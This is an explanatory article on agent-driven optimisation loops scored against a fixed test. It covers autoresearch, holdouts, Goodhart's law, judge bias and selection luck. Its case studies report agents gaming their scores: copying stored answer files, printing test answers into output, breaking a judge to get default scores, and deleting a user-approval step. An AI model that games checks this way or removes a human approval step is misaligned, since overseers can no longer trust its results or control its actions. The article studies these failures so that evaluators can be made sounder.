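# Automated optimisation of prompts, forecasting models, trading strategies and code against a scored test: where it works and where it fails

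## What is a scored improvement loop, and where did it come from?

A scored improvement loop repeatedly edits something, scores the result, and keeps the edit if the score improves. It can edit a prompt, a forecasting model, a trading strategy or a piece of software. Engineers have run these loops on computers for decades, using simple rules or random chance to generate the edits. In newer versions, the edits come from an agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run programs without a person approving each step.

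The agent version became widely known in March 2026, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released a small open-source project called autoresearch. VentureBeat reported that his announcement received more than 8.6 million views within two days.

### How autoresearch works

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) gives an agent the code for training a small language model and has the agent improve it. According to the README, three files matter. A person writes program.md, a page of plain-English instructions. The agent edits train.py, which contains the model's design, the rule that adjusts its weights during training, and every setting. Nobody edits prepare.py, which loads the data and contains the evaluator, the code that scores each version.

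Training always lasts five minutes of clock time on one graphics processor (GPU), whatever the agent has changed. That allows about 12 runs an hour, or roughly 100 in a night. It also means that large and small models are compared after equal training time. But a faster chip does more training in five minutes, so scores from different hardware are not comparable.

The loop tries to lower a single number, the metric: validation bits per byte, or val_bpb. It is the average number of binary digits the model would need to encode each byte of text that it did not train on. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) spells out the calculation:

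```
val_bpb = (sum over tokens of -ln p(token)) / (bytes of text × ln 2)
```

Tokens are the chunks of text that a language model reads and predicts, and p(token) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives each byte a probability of one half scores 1.0. Karpathy divides by bytes because the number of tokens in a text, unlike the number of bytes, depends on the model's vocabulary.

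The agent saves each edit as a commit, a snapshot in the version-control system git, so that undoing a bad idea takes one command. The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
best  = train.py as supplied
score = val_bpb of best after a 5-minute run

repeat until a person stops the loop:
    candidate = the agent's edit of best, guided by program.md and the log
    commit candidate
    result = val_bpb of candidate after a 5-minute run

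    if there is no result:       log "crash";    revert to best
    else if result < score:      log "keep";     best, score = candidate, result
    else:                        log "discard";  revert to best
```

A candidate is one version that the agent has proposed, and a trial is one scoring of one candidate. Suppose the supplied script scores 0.9980. The agent halves the batch size, the amount of text the model reads between two adjustments of its weights, so that more adjustments fit into five minutes. The run ends at 0.9940 and the commit stays. Next the agent swaps the activation function, a small formula inside each layer of the network, and gets 0.9965. That beats the supplied script but not the current best, so the agent reverts it. Then it doubles the width of the model. The GPU runs out of memory after twenty seconds, no score appears, and the agent logs a crash and returns to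 the 0.9940 version. (These numbers are invented.)

Runs often crash, so a loop needs a rule for handling crashes. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), which uses autoresearch as a test task, counts a run as failed if it crashes, runs out of memory, exceeds its time limit or prints no readable score. The agent may retry only when the cause is an obvious bug with a quick fix.

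Karpathy locks the evaluator with a written instruction that tells the agent not to edit it. This is weak protection, because the file sits beside the one the agent edits and Karpathy advises users to switch off the agent's permission checks. Some later systems have a stronger barrier. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), a program outside the code the agent can edit measures every trial, which blocks tricks such as printing a better score than the run earned.

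### What Karpathy's run produced

The press reported results from two runs. VentureBeat reported that in one, an overnight session, the agent completed 126 trials and reduced val_bpb from 0.9979 to 0.9697. This 2.8% fall means that the typical probability the model assigned to the correct byte rose from 50.1% to 51.1%. When a user asked whether anyone would notice such a difference, Karpathy replied that the gains were "real and substantial" for the computing power used.

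The better-known figure comes from a two-day run in which the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Kahn, in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026), reported that the 20 together sped up the training of a larger model by 11%.

That 11% is a saving in training time, not an 11% better model or a change in val_bpb. Karpathy maintains a public contest around nanochat, his code for training small language models, and nanochat's *Leaderboard* sets out the rules. Contestants train a model on a machine with eight H100 GPUs until it beats GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, on CORE, a combined score over 22 benchmarks. The contest measures the clock time spent on training, excluding evaluation and logging. The agent's changes cut the record from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a reduction of 10.9%.

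This is stronger evidence than the loop's own score for three reasons. The agent had worked on a 12-layer model, while the record run used 24 layers, so the changes had to carry over to a model they had not been tuned on. CORE is also a different test from val_bpb. Finally, Karpathy repeated the record run five times, with an average CORE score of 0.2690 against the 0.2565 needed. Repetition matters because CORE is noisy. Seven identical runs of the previous record had ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677, and three of them fell short of GPT-2.

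Outsiders cannot rerun the search exactly, because Karpathy used a private version of autoresearch. In the leaderboard of Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), the entry just before the agent's record came days earlier from a switch to a different training dataset, which a contributor had suggested. The switch cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, a 27% reduction and more than twice the agent's gain. A loop can try only the changes a person allows, and an agent running the public autoresearch could not have made this switch because it may not change the data.

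### Older loops of the same kind

Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the automated design of machine-learning systems. The most common form of AutoML is hyperparameter search. Hyperparameters are settings that a person chooses before training, such as how far the model's weights move at each step. Grid search tries every combination on a list, and random search samples from the list. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the most promising setting to try next. In all three methods, a program generates settings, scores them on a fixed test and keeps the best one.

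Genetic programming, which John Koza and others developed from the late 1980s, applied the same idea to whole programs. The computer keeps a population of small programs and scores each one. It then makes new programs from the better ones by swapping pieces between two of them or changing a piece at random. The method can produce designs that nobody listed in advance, but most random changes to a program break it, so much of the search is wasted.

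Language models reduced that weakness because they are trained on a great deal of code and their edits usually run. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a language model with an automatic evaluator, which rejects the plausible falsehoods that language models sometimes produce. FunSearch was used on the cap set problem, where the goal is to find the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. According to *Materials science in the era of large language models*, the language model combined features of the best programs so far into new ones, and a small checking program tested whether each resulting set was valid and counted its points. FunSearch beat the best known results on important problems. Another system, Eureka,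 used a similar loop to write reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's behaviour during training, and on most tasks they did better than those written by human experts.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, extended the method to code in any programming language, and the company has used it on production software as well as mathematics. The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and a scoring function that the system cannot modify (*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026). The process then works much like genetic programming. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system takes example programs from a database and shows them to the language model. The model writes a modification, the evaluator scores it, and only correct programs with high scores enter the database. To stop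 the whole population from converging on one idea too early, AlphaEvolve can evolve groups of programs separately or preserve good programs of different lengths and complexities.

Autoresearch is simpler than its predecessors in that it has no population of candidates. One agent improves one file along a single path, and it usually discards an edit at the first comparison if that edit would improve the score only after two more edits.

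### What changes when a language model writes the edits

A hyperparameter search over five learning rates and four batch sizes chooses among 20 combinations that a person set in advance. An agent that edits a code file can make changes that nobody listed, such as replacing the optimiser, deleting a layer or adding a technique from a paper it has read, and it can use the result of the last trial to choose the next. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) contrasts this approach with the random character flips of genetic programming, since the model takes account of the code's syntax, the logic of the parent program and any advice from the user.

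In a Hacker News thread, a reader said the improvements on the project's chart looked like ordinary tuning and asked how Bayesian optimisation would do with the same number of five-minute runs. Karpathy conceded that many of the changes were tuning and that the models seemed unwilling to pursue an open-ended research direction without more prompting. But he argued that the idea of a hyperparameter loses its meaning once an agent can rewrite anything. He added that an agent working in sequence can find a good value by repeated halving, while a conventional sweep wastes computing power on many values at once. He later described a second round, in which he pointed the agent to a related project for ideas. That round cut the record again, to 1.65 hours, and some of the useful changes were new architecture code that no list of settings would have contained.

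The agent was free to edit anything, though in its default form it made limited use of that freedom. The same chart also shows a drawback. A reader in the thread noticed that the last improvement the loop had kept was a change of random seed from 42 to 137. The seed is the arbitrary number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the model's starting weights. Changing it shifts the score slightly by chance and yields nothing to learn or reuse. Most people listing settings to search would leave the seed out, but an agent that can edit anything can change it, and the rule of keeping whatever scores better does not distinguish a lucky seed from a real improvement.

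### The claim that the loop works on anything with a score

Karpathy presented autoresearch as a tool for more than language models. In a post that Kahn quoted, he wrote that an agent swarm could take on "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". WPP's *Autoresearch*, an article from the advertising company's research group, drops the efficiency condition: "If you can measure success, the agent can optimize for it." The article names four places to apply autoresearch, and people have since tried all of them.

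For prompts, the agent rewrites the instructions given to a language model and scores the model's answers to questions whose correct answers are known. For forecasting, it edits a model of, for example, sales or electricity demand and scores the model's error on past dates. For trading, it edits the rules for buying and selling and scores their profit in a backtest, a simulation on past prices. For ordinary software, it edits a program and scores the program's speed or the number of tests it passes. Willison reported an early example in which Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used a variant of autoresearch to speed up Liquid, the company's template software.

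WPP's experiment with autoresearch covered none of the four. It was another overnight run on nanochat, with 70 trials, about $60 in model fees and a reported gain of 11.26% in time to GPT-2. Language-model training suits the method unusually well. Text is plentiful, so the score can be computed on a large amount of it, and predicting text well is close to what the trainer wants. Karpathy's condition concerns only how efficiently the score can be computed, not whether it measures what one cares about. That second question is the subject of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it.

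### Search data and holdout

For example, a shop might want a prompt that sorts customer emails into complaints and questions. Its staff label 100 emails by hand, and the loop scores its candidate prompts on 60 of them. These 60 are the search data, which many papers call the validation or development set. The other 40 are the holdout, which neither the agent nor the keep-or-discard rule can use. The shop uses the holdout once, to check whether the winning prompt's gain on the search data also appears there.

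The starting prompt sorts 45 of the 60 and 30 of the 40 correctly, which is 75% on both. After 50 trials, the winning prompt sorts 54 of the 60 correctly, or 90%, but only 32 of the 40, or 80%. The gain is 15 points in the loop and 5 points on the holdout. The transfer, which is the share of the gain that also appears on the holdout, is therefore one third.

Some of the winner's edits were probably sound, such as a rule that a demand for a refund is a complaint. Others may have fitted chance patterns in the 60 emails, such as a rule that messages mentioning Tuesday are complaints. This is overfitting, which means fitting the search data so closely that performance on new data is worse than the score suggests. Part of the gap may also be selection luck from picking the highest of 50 noisy scores. The remaining 5 points amount to only two emails, so a careful shop would want a bigger holdout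 before trusting them.

In autoresearch, the validation text is search data in this sense, despite its name. The model never trains on it, but the loop uses it to decide whether to keep or revert each change, and the public version has no separate holdout. Within days of the release, a researcher asked Karpathy on the project's discussion page whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. The 20 changes in the nanochat record also held up on a larger model and a different benchmark, which partly addresses the concern for those changes, but a loop that stops at its own best score doesn't include such a check.

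## When does a higher score mean a better result?

The holdout in the email example showed the shop that about 10 of its 15 points would not carry over to new emails, but it could not show whether the labels were right. If the staff had labelled every polite complaint as a question, a prompt that repeated their mistake would score well on all 100 emails, including the 40 in the holdout.

A reported gain is the sum of four parts:

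```
reported gain = real improvement
              + change in metric error
              + change in leakage
              + selection luck
```

Real improvement is the part of the score gain that the user wanted. Metric error is the gap between what the metric rewards and what the user wants, which wrong labels can cause. Leakage is information that a candidate has in the test but would not have in real use. For example, a backtest might let a strategy use a day's closing price to decide whether to buy that morning. Selection luck here includes overfitting, because both depend on the particular cases in the search data and fade on new ones.

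Only changes in metric error and leakage matter, because an error that affects every candidate equally cancels out when scores are compared. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a judge that gives every answer the same undeserved bonus still ranks the answers correctly. Errors that favour some candidates over others do harm, because the optimisation loop keeps whichever candidate scores higher.

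Testing a candidate on held-out cases with the same evaluator shows how much of its score came from luck during selection, because new cases bring new random noise. It also exposes a candidate that memorised the answers to the search questions, since those answers don't help on different questions. It doesn't correct flaws in the evaluator, such as a judge's bias or a backtest's use of future prices, because they affect new cases in the same way.

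### A judge that favours long copy

Suppose a shop asks an agent to improve the prompt that writes its product descriptions. Sales figures take weeks to arrive, so the agent tests each prompt with a language-model judge, a second model that passes or fails each description. The starting prompt passes on 20 of 40 products and the winning prompt on 32, a gain of 30 percentage points. On 40 products that the agent never used, the two prompts pass on 20 and 30, so 25 of the 30 points carry over. When customers judge the descriptions of those same 40 unused products, they pass 20 of the old versions and 22 of the new, a gain of 5 points.

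In this invented example, 5 points came from selection luck, 5 from real improvement and 20 from metric error. The winning prompt specifies twice as many words, and the judge tends to pass longer texts. Descriptions of new products are just as long, so the judge tends to pass them too.

LLM judges can favour longer text. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, though it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When all summaries had to fit a fixed length budget, the figure fell to 57%. The study collected no human ratings, so some of the longer summaries may have been better.

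*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five model judges pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, so a fair judge would call a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred brevity. A loop's bias therefore depends on which judge it uses, though these judges date from 2024 and 2025 and newer ones may differ. Formatting mattered more than length. On 30 pairs with the same content, two people preferred the version with markdown (headings, bullets and bold type) 57% of the time, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

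A loop can raise its score substantially by matching a judge's preferences. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on loops that tuned prompts for legal document review. In one, a judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The loop found a prompt that filled every explanation with the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The agent's precision in finding faulty clauses did not change. The marketing loop in monkfrom.earth's *Karpathy's AutoResearch* raised a landing-page prompt's score from 56% to 92% on a checklist of yes-or-no questions that a language model answered, but nobody has compared those scores with what visitors bought.

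Other judge-scored gains have held up when a different judge scored them. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) rescored the outputs of prompts chosen with a Llama judge, using judges from other model families, and the new method kept its lead over an older one. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) added a human check, in which one researcher labelled 48 citation decisions without seeing the judge's verdicts. A judge from another company agreed with those labels at least as well as the original judge did, and it measured a larger gain from the optimised prompt (0.129, against the original judge's 0.069). The human labels are the most important evidence here, because judges from different companies can share a bias, as did the four that favoured markdown, which came from three companies.

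Some precautions are easy to take. Zarei and colleagues found that swapping the order of two summaries flipped up to 53% of a judge's verdicts on which was better. Allowing "equal" as an answer and having the judge assess each criterion separately cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. In Wahi's code-review loop, four rounds of rewriting the judge's scoring instructions achieved nothing, but making the judge write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%. However, a tuned model had supplied most of those reference scores. The judge also has to be capable enough. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), the weakest of four judges rated a model's stories above those of expert human writers, while the other three preferred the human writers' stories.

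### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical patterns tend to break down when someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens.

The regressional variant needs only an imperfect metric. If the metric equals the goal plus an error, picking the highest score also picks a large error. When both follow a bell curve and are independent, the expected real lead is

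```
real lead = measured lead × V(goal) / (V(goal) + V(error))
```

where V is the variance, a measure of spread. Say an agent proposes 50 sales-forecasting models, and their true accuracy varies about as much as the noise in one month's test. A model that beats the average by 4 points on the test is then really ahead by about 2. If the error is random noise, the other 2 points are selection luck and a holdout exposes them. If the error is a fixed quirk of how the metric treats that model, they are metric error and the holdout repeats them.

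In the extremal variant, the metric tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not beyond it. A backtest that assumes a trader's own orders don't move prices is nearly right for small orders, but a search for profit will increase the order size until that assumption fails.

Wahi works out a small example exactly. A model can give five answers. Three of them make up 96% of its output, and the metric scores them 0, 0.45 and 0.80 when their true quality is 0, 0.50 and 0.90. The two rare answers have a true quality of 0.40 and 0.10 but score 0.92 and 1.00. A program draws a number of answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Wahi's formula gives these averages:

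| Answers drawn | Metric score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

This metric would pass a check on ordinary answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight draws more than doubles the quality, but choosing from a hundred gives a worse result than a single draw, even though the score keeps rising. The metric has no random noise, so a holdout would give the same misleading scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether optimising a metric further is useless or harmful depends on how the metric's errors are distributed, especially how often very large errors occur.

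Causal Goodhart occurs when a metric is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so length predicts quality, but a prompt that demands 300 words makes answers longer without adding information.

In the adversarial variant, a second party has its own goal. An agent rewarded for passing a test suite might write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this variant out in 2022 because its models were too weak to use such strategies. By 2026, agents in Wahi's legal-review loops were copying from stored answer files.

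### What a reliable metric needs

A metric has to track the aim among the best-scoring candidates, because the search will select from those. One test is to score edits whose value is already known. A metric that doesn't separate the useful edits from the useless ones is unsuitable for automated optimisation. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) ran this test on 12 improvements from published training recipes and 8 edits designed to raise only the search score. On average, 93% of the gain from the published improvements carried over to a separate evaluation, compared with 11% of the gain from the other edits.

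A search can be checked while it runs by scoring its top few candidates on an independent measure. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) used a loop to further train a 30-billion-parameter language model for a reasoning contest. In later rounds, candidates raised the internal score to a record 0.93–0.94, while their score on the contest's public leaderboard stayed at 0.84–0.85. The agent that set the search policy could see both scores, and it switched from seeking higher internal scores to seeking changes that improved the leaderboard score, even at the expense of the internal one.

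The metric's noise must also be small compared with the gains sought. It can be estimated by scoring the unchanged starting version about ten times and calculating the standard deviation, s, of the results. The difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of about 1.4s, so a gain of less than roughly 2.8s could easily be chance. The threshold is higher still when the best of many trials is chosen. Repeated scoring on the same cases does not measure the noise that comes from having few cases. Most of Wahi's holdouts contained four to eight cases, so one case moved the result by 12 to 25 points.

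Averaging repeated scores reduces noise but costs money, so the metric must be cheap enough to repeat. Detecting a gain of size g takes about 8 × (s/g)² scorings of each version, where s is the standard deviation of repeated scores. If s is 2 points and the gain is 1 point, each version needs 32 scorings. Multiplying the total number of scorings by the price of one shows, before the run, whether the metric is cheap enough. In a run for which Wahi kept full accounts, evaluation used about 45 million tokens, while diagnosing faults and writing and reviewing the edits used about 15,000. Shi and colleagues did not have the budget to repeat every trial, so in each round they had one of their eight agents rerun the unchanged baseline to measure the noise.

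A higher score must keep indicating a better result for as long as the optimised version is in use. A trading signal may fade once other traders act on it, and a demand model may fail after prices change. Developers can test this by dividing past data into several periods and checking in each one whether the versions that scored higher also did better afterwards. If they did so in only two periods out of five, the score is a poor basis for a search.

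Finally, the agent must be unable to change the metric or read the test's answers. Someone can check this by logging in with the agent's permissions and trying to open the answer file and edit the evaluator. One of Wahi's agents scored 100% on a contract suite when it had access to old result files and 68% when it didn't.

### Langfuse: the loop removed what the tests left out

Langfuse's *We Used Autoresearch on Our AI Skill* is a first-hand account from a company whose software stores and tracks the prompts that other companies' programs use. A skill is a set of written instructions that a coding agent loads for a particular job. This one explained how to find the prompts written into a customer's code and move them into Langfuse. The evaluator ran an agent with the skill on six small codebases built for the purpose and calculated

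```
score = 0.5 × correctness + 0.3 × completeness + 0.2 × efficiency
```

The score measured correctness with automatic checks of the resulting code, completeness by the share of prompts moved, and efficiency by how few turns the agent took. It rose from 0.35 to 0.824 in 14 experiments. The Langfuse team then read the edits one by one.

| Edit to the skill | Why the score rose | Effect in real use |
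|---|---|---|
| Removed the step where the user approves the plan | The test had no user, so the agent planned and never acted | The agent rewrites a customer's code without asking |
| Removed the instruction to fetch current documentation | Fewer turns | The skill fails silently when Langfuse's interface changes |
| Removed the sections on reusing shared prompt text and on linking prompts to activity logs | No test covered either, so the loss cost nothing | Users lose help with features they need |
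| Added a full inventory of prompts before any code changes | The agent stopped losing track in a codebase with 12 prompts | Useful |
| Added a prominent warning to write variables in double braces | The agent stopped uploading broken prompts | Useful |

Removing the approval step produced the largest single improvement, raising correctness from 0 to 1 on three of the six codebases. Selection luck does not explain this gain, because six new codebases tested in the same way, with no user present, would have rewarded the same edit. A simulated user who approves sensible plans would have removed the reason for the edit, and one test that required linked logs would have protected that section. The team kept the useful edits and discarded the rest.

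### Agentic-imodels: interpretability as a score

Langfuse left out things it could have tested. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) faced a harder problem in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, because interpretability has no obvious unit of measurement. They wanted statistical models that predict a number from a table of data and that a language model can understand by reading a printed description.

To measure interpretability, the evaluator generates data from a known formula, fits the candidate model to the data and prints the model as text. GPT-4o receives only this text and a question, such as what the model predicts when the first input is 2 and the others are 0. The interpretability score is the share of questions GPT-4o answers correctly, within a numerical tolerance. A separate metric ranks the candidate's prediction error on 65 datasets. The coding agent tried to improve both metrics.

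The researchers used 43 of the 200 questions in the loop and held back the other 157, which exposed some cheating. Several models scored high in the loop but much lower on the held-back questions, and the researchers often found answers to the loop questions in the text these models printed. For the remaining models, the correlation between loop and holdout scores was 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match. This somewhat overstates how well loop scores predict holdout scores, because the researchers had first excluded the models with the largest gaps between the two.

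They also changed the evaluator, which a holdout alone does not do. Scores from GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.83 and 0.85. On 16 new datasets, the evolved models still offered better combinations of accuracy and readability than the standard ones. To test usefulness, they gave four data-analysis agents 13 research questions for which experts had written reference analyses. Access to the evolved models raised the agents' average marks by 8% to 73%, while recommending two existing packages in the same words had little effect. GPT-4o also marked these analyses, but it had an expert's answer to compare against.

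These checks can still miss differences between what a model prints and how it predicts, as the researchers' own description of HingeEBM, one of the best models, shows. HingeEBM predicts in two stages but prints only a simplified version of the first. In one example, the true effect of an input has a slope of 1.5 above zero and 0.3 below it, but the printed equation gives a single slope of 1.54. For an input of −2, a reader would calculate an effect of about −3.1 when the true effect is −0.6. The hidden second stage captures the change in slope that the printed equation omits. Three of the other nine models in the published library also print something simpler than what they use to predict.

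Singh and colleagues present this as a design pattern, and a simplified summary can be useful. But someone who needs to know what the model will do may get a wrong answer from it, and more questions of the same type might not reveal the error. A more direct test would compare the printed equation's predictions with the model's on many random inputs.

### One number or several

Singh and colleagues kept accuracy and interpretability separate and looked for models that did well on both. Most loops instead add their aims into one number, so a gain on one can make up for a loss on another. With Langfuse's weights, a 25-point rise in efficiency offsets a 10-point fall in correctness. A combined score is reasonable if the team would knowingly accept that trade-off, and it works well when the aims have a common unit such as money. In other cases, readers can't tell from the total what changed. In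 *100 autonomous iterations. What I learned running Karpathy's autoResearch in the wild*, rahul describes a trading loop that combined the largest fall from a peak, the return per trade, the number of trades and other quantities into one score. The score roughly doubled over 100 iterations, which could mean that the strategy earned more, lost less in bad periods or just traded more often.

An average over many cases hides losses in the same way. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, ran a loop on a model that predicts how much land burns around the world. Two candidates scored 0.6774 and 0.6767 overall, a difference within the noise, but the first had lowered the score for northern forests by 0.086 and the second by only 0.004. Choosing by the overall score alone would have selected the candidate that did more damage to the northern forest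 predictions. This is one clean run, so it does not establish how often the problem occurs.

The alternative is to keep one score and add pass-or-fail constraints. In the fire example, a rule that no region may lose more than 0.02 would have rejected the first candidate and allowed the second. Constraints suit requirements that must be met however much a candidate improves elsewhere, such as the approval step in Langfuse's skill. They can also catch broken candidates. In an early version of Wahi's code-review loop, an edit replaced the judge's scoring instructions with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the evaluator filled in a default score of 3 out of 5 each time, and the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. A check that the output was readable would have stopped that edit.

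Constraints have drawbacks. Someone has to choose each threshold, and the loop may let results worsen as far as the threshold allows. Noise also causes false rejections. If each of 20 independent constraints wrongly rejects a good candidate 5% of the time, the loop rejects 64% of good candidates. Constraints also protect only what someone thought to list. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) found that when the agent was given several metrics, with an explanation of why each one mattered, it still focused too much on the main metric, though less than before. The agent never checked whether the metric itself was sound, and people had to look for the problem between runs.

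## How large a gain will a loop report when nothing has improved?

Suppose an agent writes 100 new versions of the shop's email prompt, and all of them would do exactly as well as the original on future emails. If the loop scores them on 100 emails and picks the best, luck alone can easily make that version look 5 points better than the original. The expected size of this false gain depends on the number of candidates tried, the number of examples and how much the candidates' answers differ.

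### The luckiest of many equal candidates

A candidate's measured gain is the average difference between its score and the original's on the same n examples. If the differences on individual examples have a standard deviation of s, the measured gain has a standard deviation of s/√n. With s = 0.2 and n = 100, that is 0.02, or 2 points.

The remaining step is to find how far above zero the luckiest of k candidates lands. If the measured gains follow a bell curve, the chance that one candidate lands more than z standard deviations above zero is at most e^(−z²/2). Among k candidates, the expected number that land so high is at most k times that, which falls to one at z = √(2 ln k). Luck rarely carries a candidate much further, so

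```
expected false gain ≈ (s / √n) × √(2 ln k)
```

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, apply this formula to prompt searches and treat it as an order-of-magnitude guide. It runs somewhat high. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, uses a closer approximation from finance, which replaces √(2 ln k) with

```
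K(k) = 0.423 × z(1 − 1/k) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(2.718 k))
```

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. For s = 0.2 and n = 100, the expected false gains in points are:

| Trials | Simple formula | Closer formula | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Running 1,000 trials instead of 100 adds only 1.5 points to the gain expected from luck. That gain also shrinks slowly as the test set grows, and halving it from 5.0 points takes 400 examples instead of 100.

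The value of s depends on how many results the edits change. When each answer is either right or wrong, s² is roughly the share of examples that exactly one of the two versions gets right. An edit with s = 0.2 therefore changes the result on 4 emails in 100. A rewrite that changes 20 in 100 has an s of 0.45, and the best of 100 such rewrites will appear to gain 11 points. Giummarra and colleagues measured values of s between 0.18 and 0.32 in four prompt searches.

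### What correlated candidates change

The figures in the table are for candidates whose measured gains are independent. In practice, an agent often proposes variations on one idea, which tend to succeed and fail on the same examples. If every pair of measured gains has a correlation of ρ, the expected false gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For 100 trials, a correlation of 0.75 halves it from 5.0 points to 2.5.

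The effect can be large. Gençay ran searches in which language models proposed about 100 trading strategies each, and found that the strategies' returns varied only as much as 6 to 8 independent ones would. In the example above, the best of seven independent candidates gains about 2.7 points by luck. A user who enters the full number of trials in the formula will often overestimate the gain from luck, which is safer than underestimating it.

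Near-duplicates can lower the bar for acceptance if the loop estimates the noise from its own scores. Gençay's loop accepted a strategy only if its score exceeded the standard deviation of all scores so far multiplied by K(k). The deflated Sharpe ratio, a test for trading strategies, uses the same threshold after a search has ended. Adding a mediocre near-duplicate raises K(k) slightly but shrinks the standard deviation more, so the bar falls. If 100 trials are followed by 100 more that all score exactly the average, the bar drops by 23%. An agent could get a weak strategy accepted this way without improving it. Gençay's remedies are to set a minimum standard deviation before the search starts and to use a bar that never falls.

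### How much of a measured gain to believe

The formula for selection luck describes candidates that are all equally good. Real candidates differ, so a high score is evidence of some real improvement. The formula for regressional Goodhart from the previous section estimates how much, once it allows for the average effect of an edit:

```
expected true gain = m + w × (measured gain − m)
w = v / (v + s²/n)
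```

Here m is the average true gain and v is the variance of the true gains. Statisticians call the adjustment shrinkage.

Suppose edits lower accuracy by 1 point on average, because most changes to a working prompt do slight harm, and their true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point. With 100 examples, the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, so the weight on the measurement is w = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. A measured gain of 6 points then implies an expected true gain of −1 + 0.2 × 7 = 0.4 points. With 1,600 examples, the noise falls to 0.5 points and w rises to 0.8, so a measured gain of only 2 points implies an expected true gain of 1.4 points.

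With a complete trial log, m can be estimated as the average measured gain, and v as the variance of the measured gains minus the noise variance. In the example, the measured gains would have a variance of 5, of which 4 is noise, leaving 1 for v. The formula does not include the number of trials because more trials raise the winner's measured gain, which the formula already discounts. However, the formula assumes that true gains follow a bell curve. If most edits do nothing and one fixes a serious bug, it will discount the gain from the bug fix far too heavily.

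### Why learning from past scores makes the problem worse

Autoresearch builds each candidate on the last winner rather than on the original, so lucky gains can add up. Suppose each edit changes the results on 4 of 100 emails, and each change is as likely to cause a mistake as to correct one. An edit then gains 4 points with probability 1/16 and 2 points with probability 4/16, and the loop discards edits that don't raise the score. The average false gain is 0.75 points per trial, or 7.5 points over ten trials if the edits affect different emails. If all ten edits were instead made separately to the original, the best would gain only about 3 points on average.

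A searcher who uses every score, including the bad ones, can do far more damage. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on the leaderboards of machine-learning contests, where contestants submit answers and see how many match a hidden set of labels. Suppose the labels are 10,000 coin flips, so that nobody can really predict them. A version of the attack works like this:

1. Submit 1,000 lists of random yes-or-no answers and note each score.
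2. Flip every answer in any list that scored below 50%, so that it now scores above 50%.
3. For each label, submit the answer that most of the lists give.

After the flips, an average list scores only 50.4%. On a typical label, about 504 of the 1,000 lists are right, give or take 16. That slight lead is enough for the majority to be right on about 60% of the labels. On new coin flips the same method of voting scores 50%, because the lists contain no information about them. The best single list scores about 51.6% on the reused labels, so combining the lists produces a false gain about six times as large as picking the best one. (Blum and Hardt's original version discards the low-scoring lists, which wastes half the information.)

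The gap between the vote and the best single list widens with more trials. With 4,000 lists, the vote reaches 69% and the best single list 51.8%. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) gives the general rates for k candidates scored on n test examples. The largest error grows roughly as √(ln k / n) if the candidates are fixed in advance, but can grow as √(k/n) if each candidate can depend on earlier scores.

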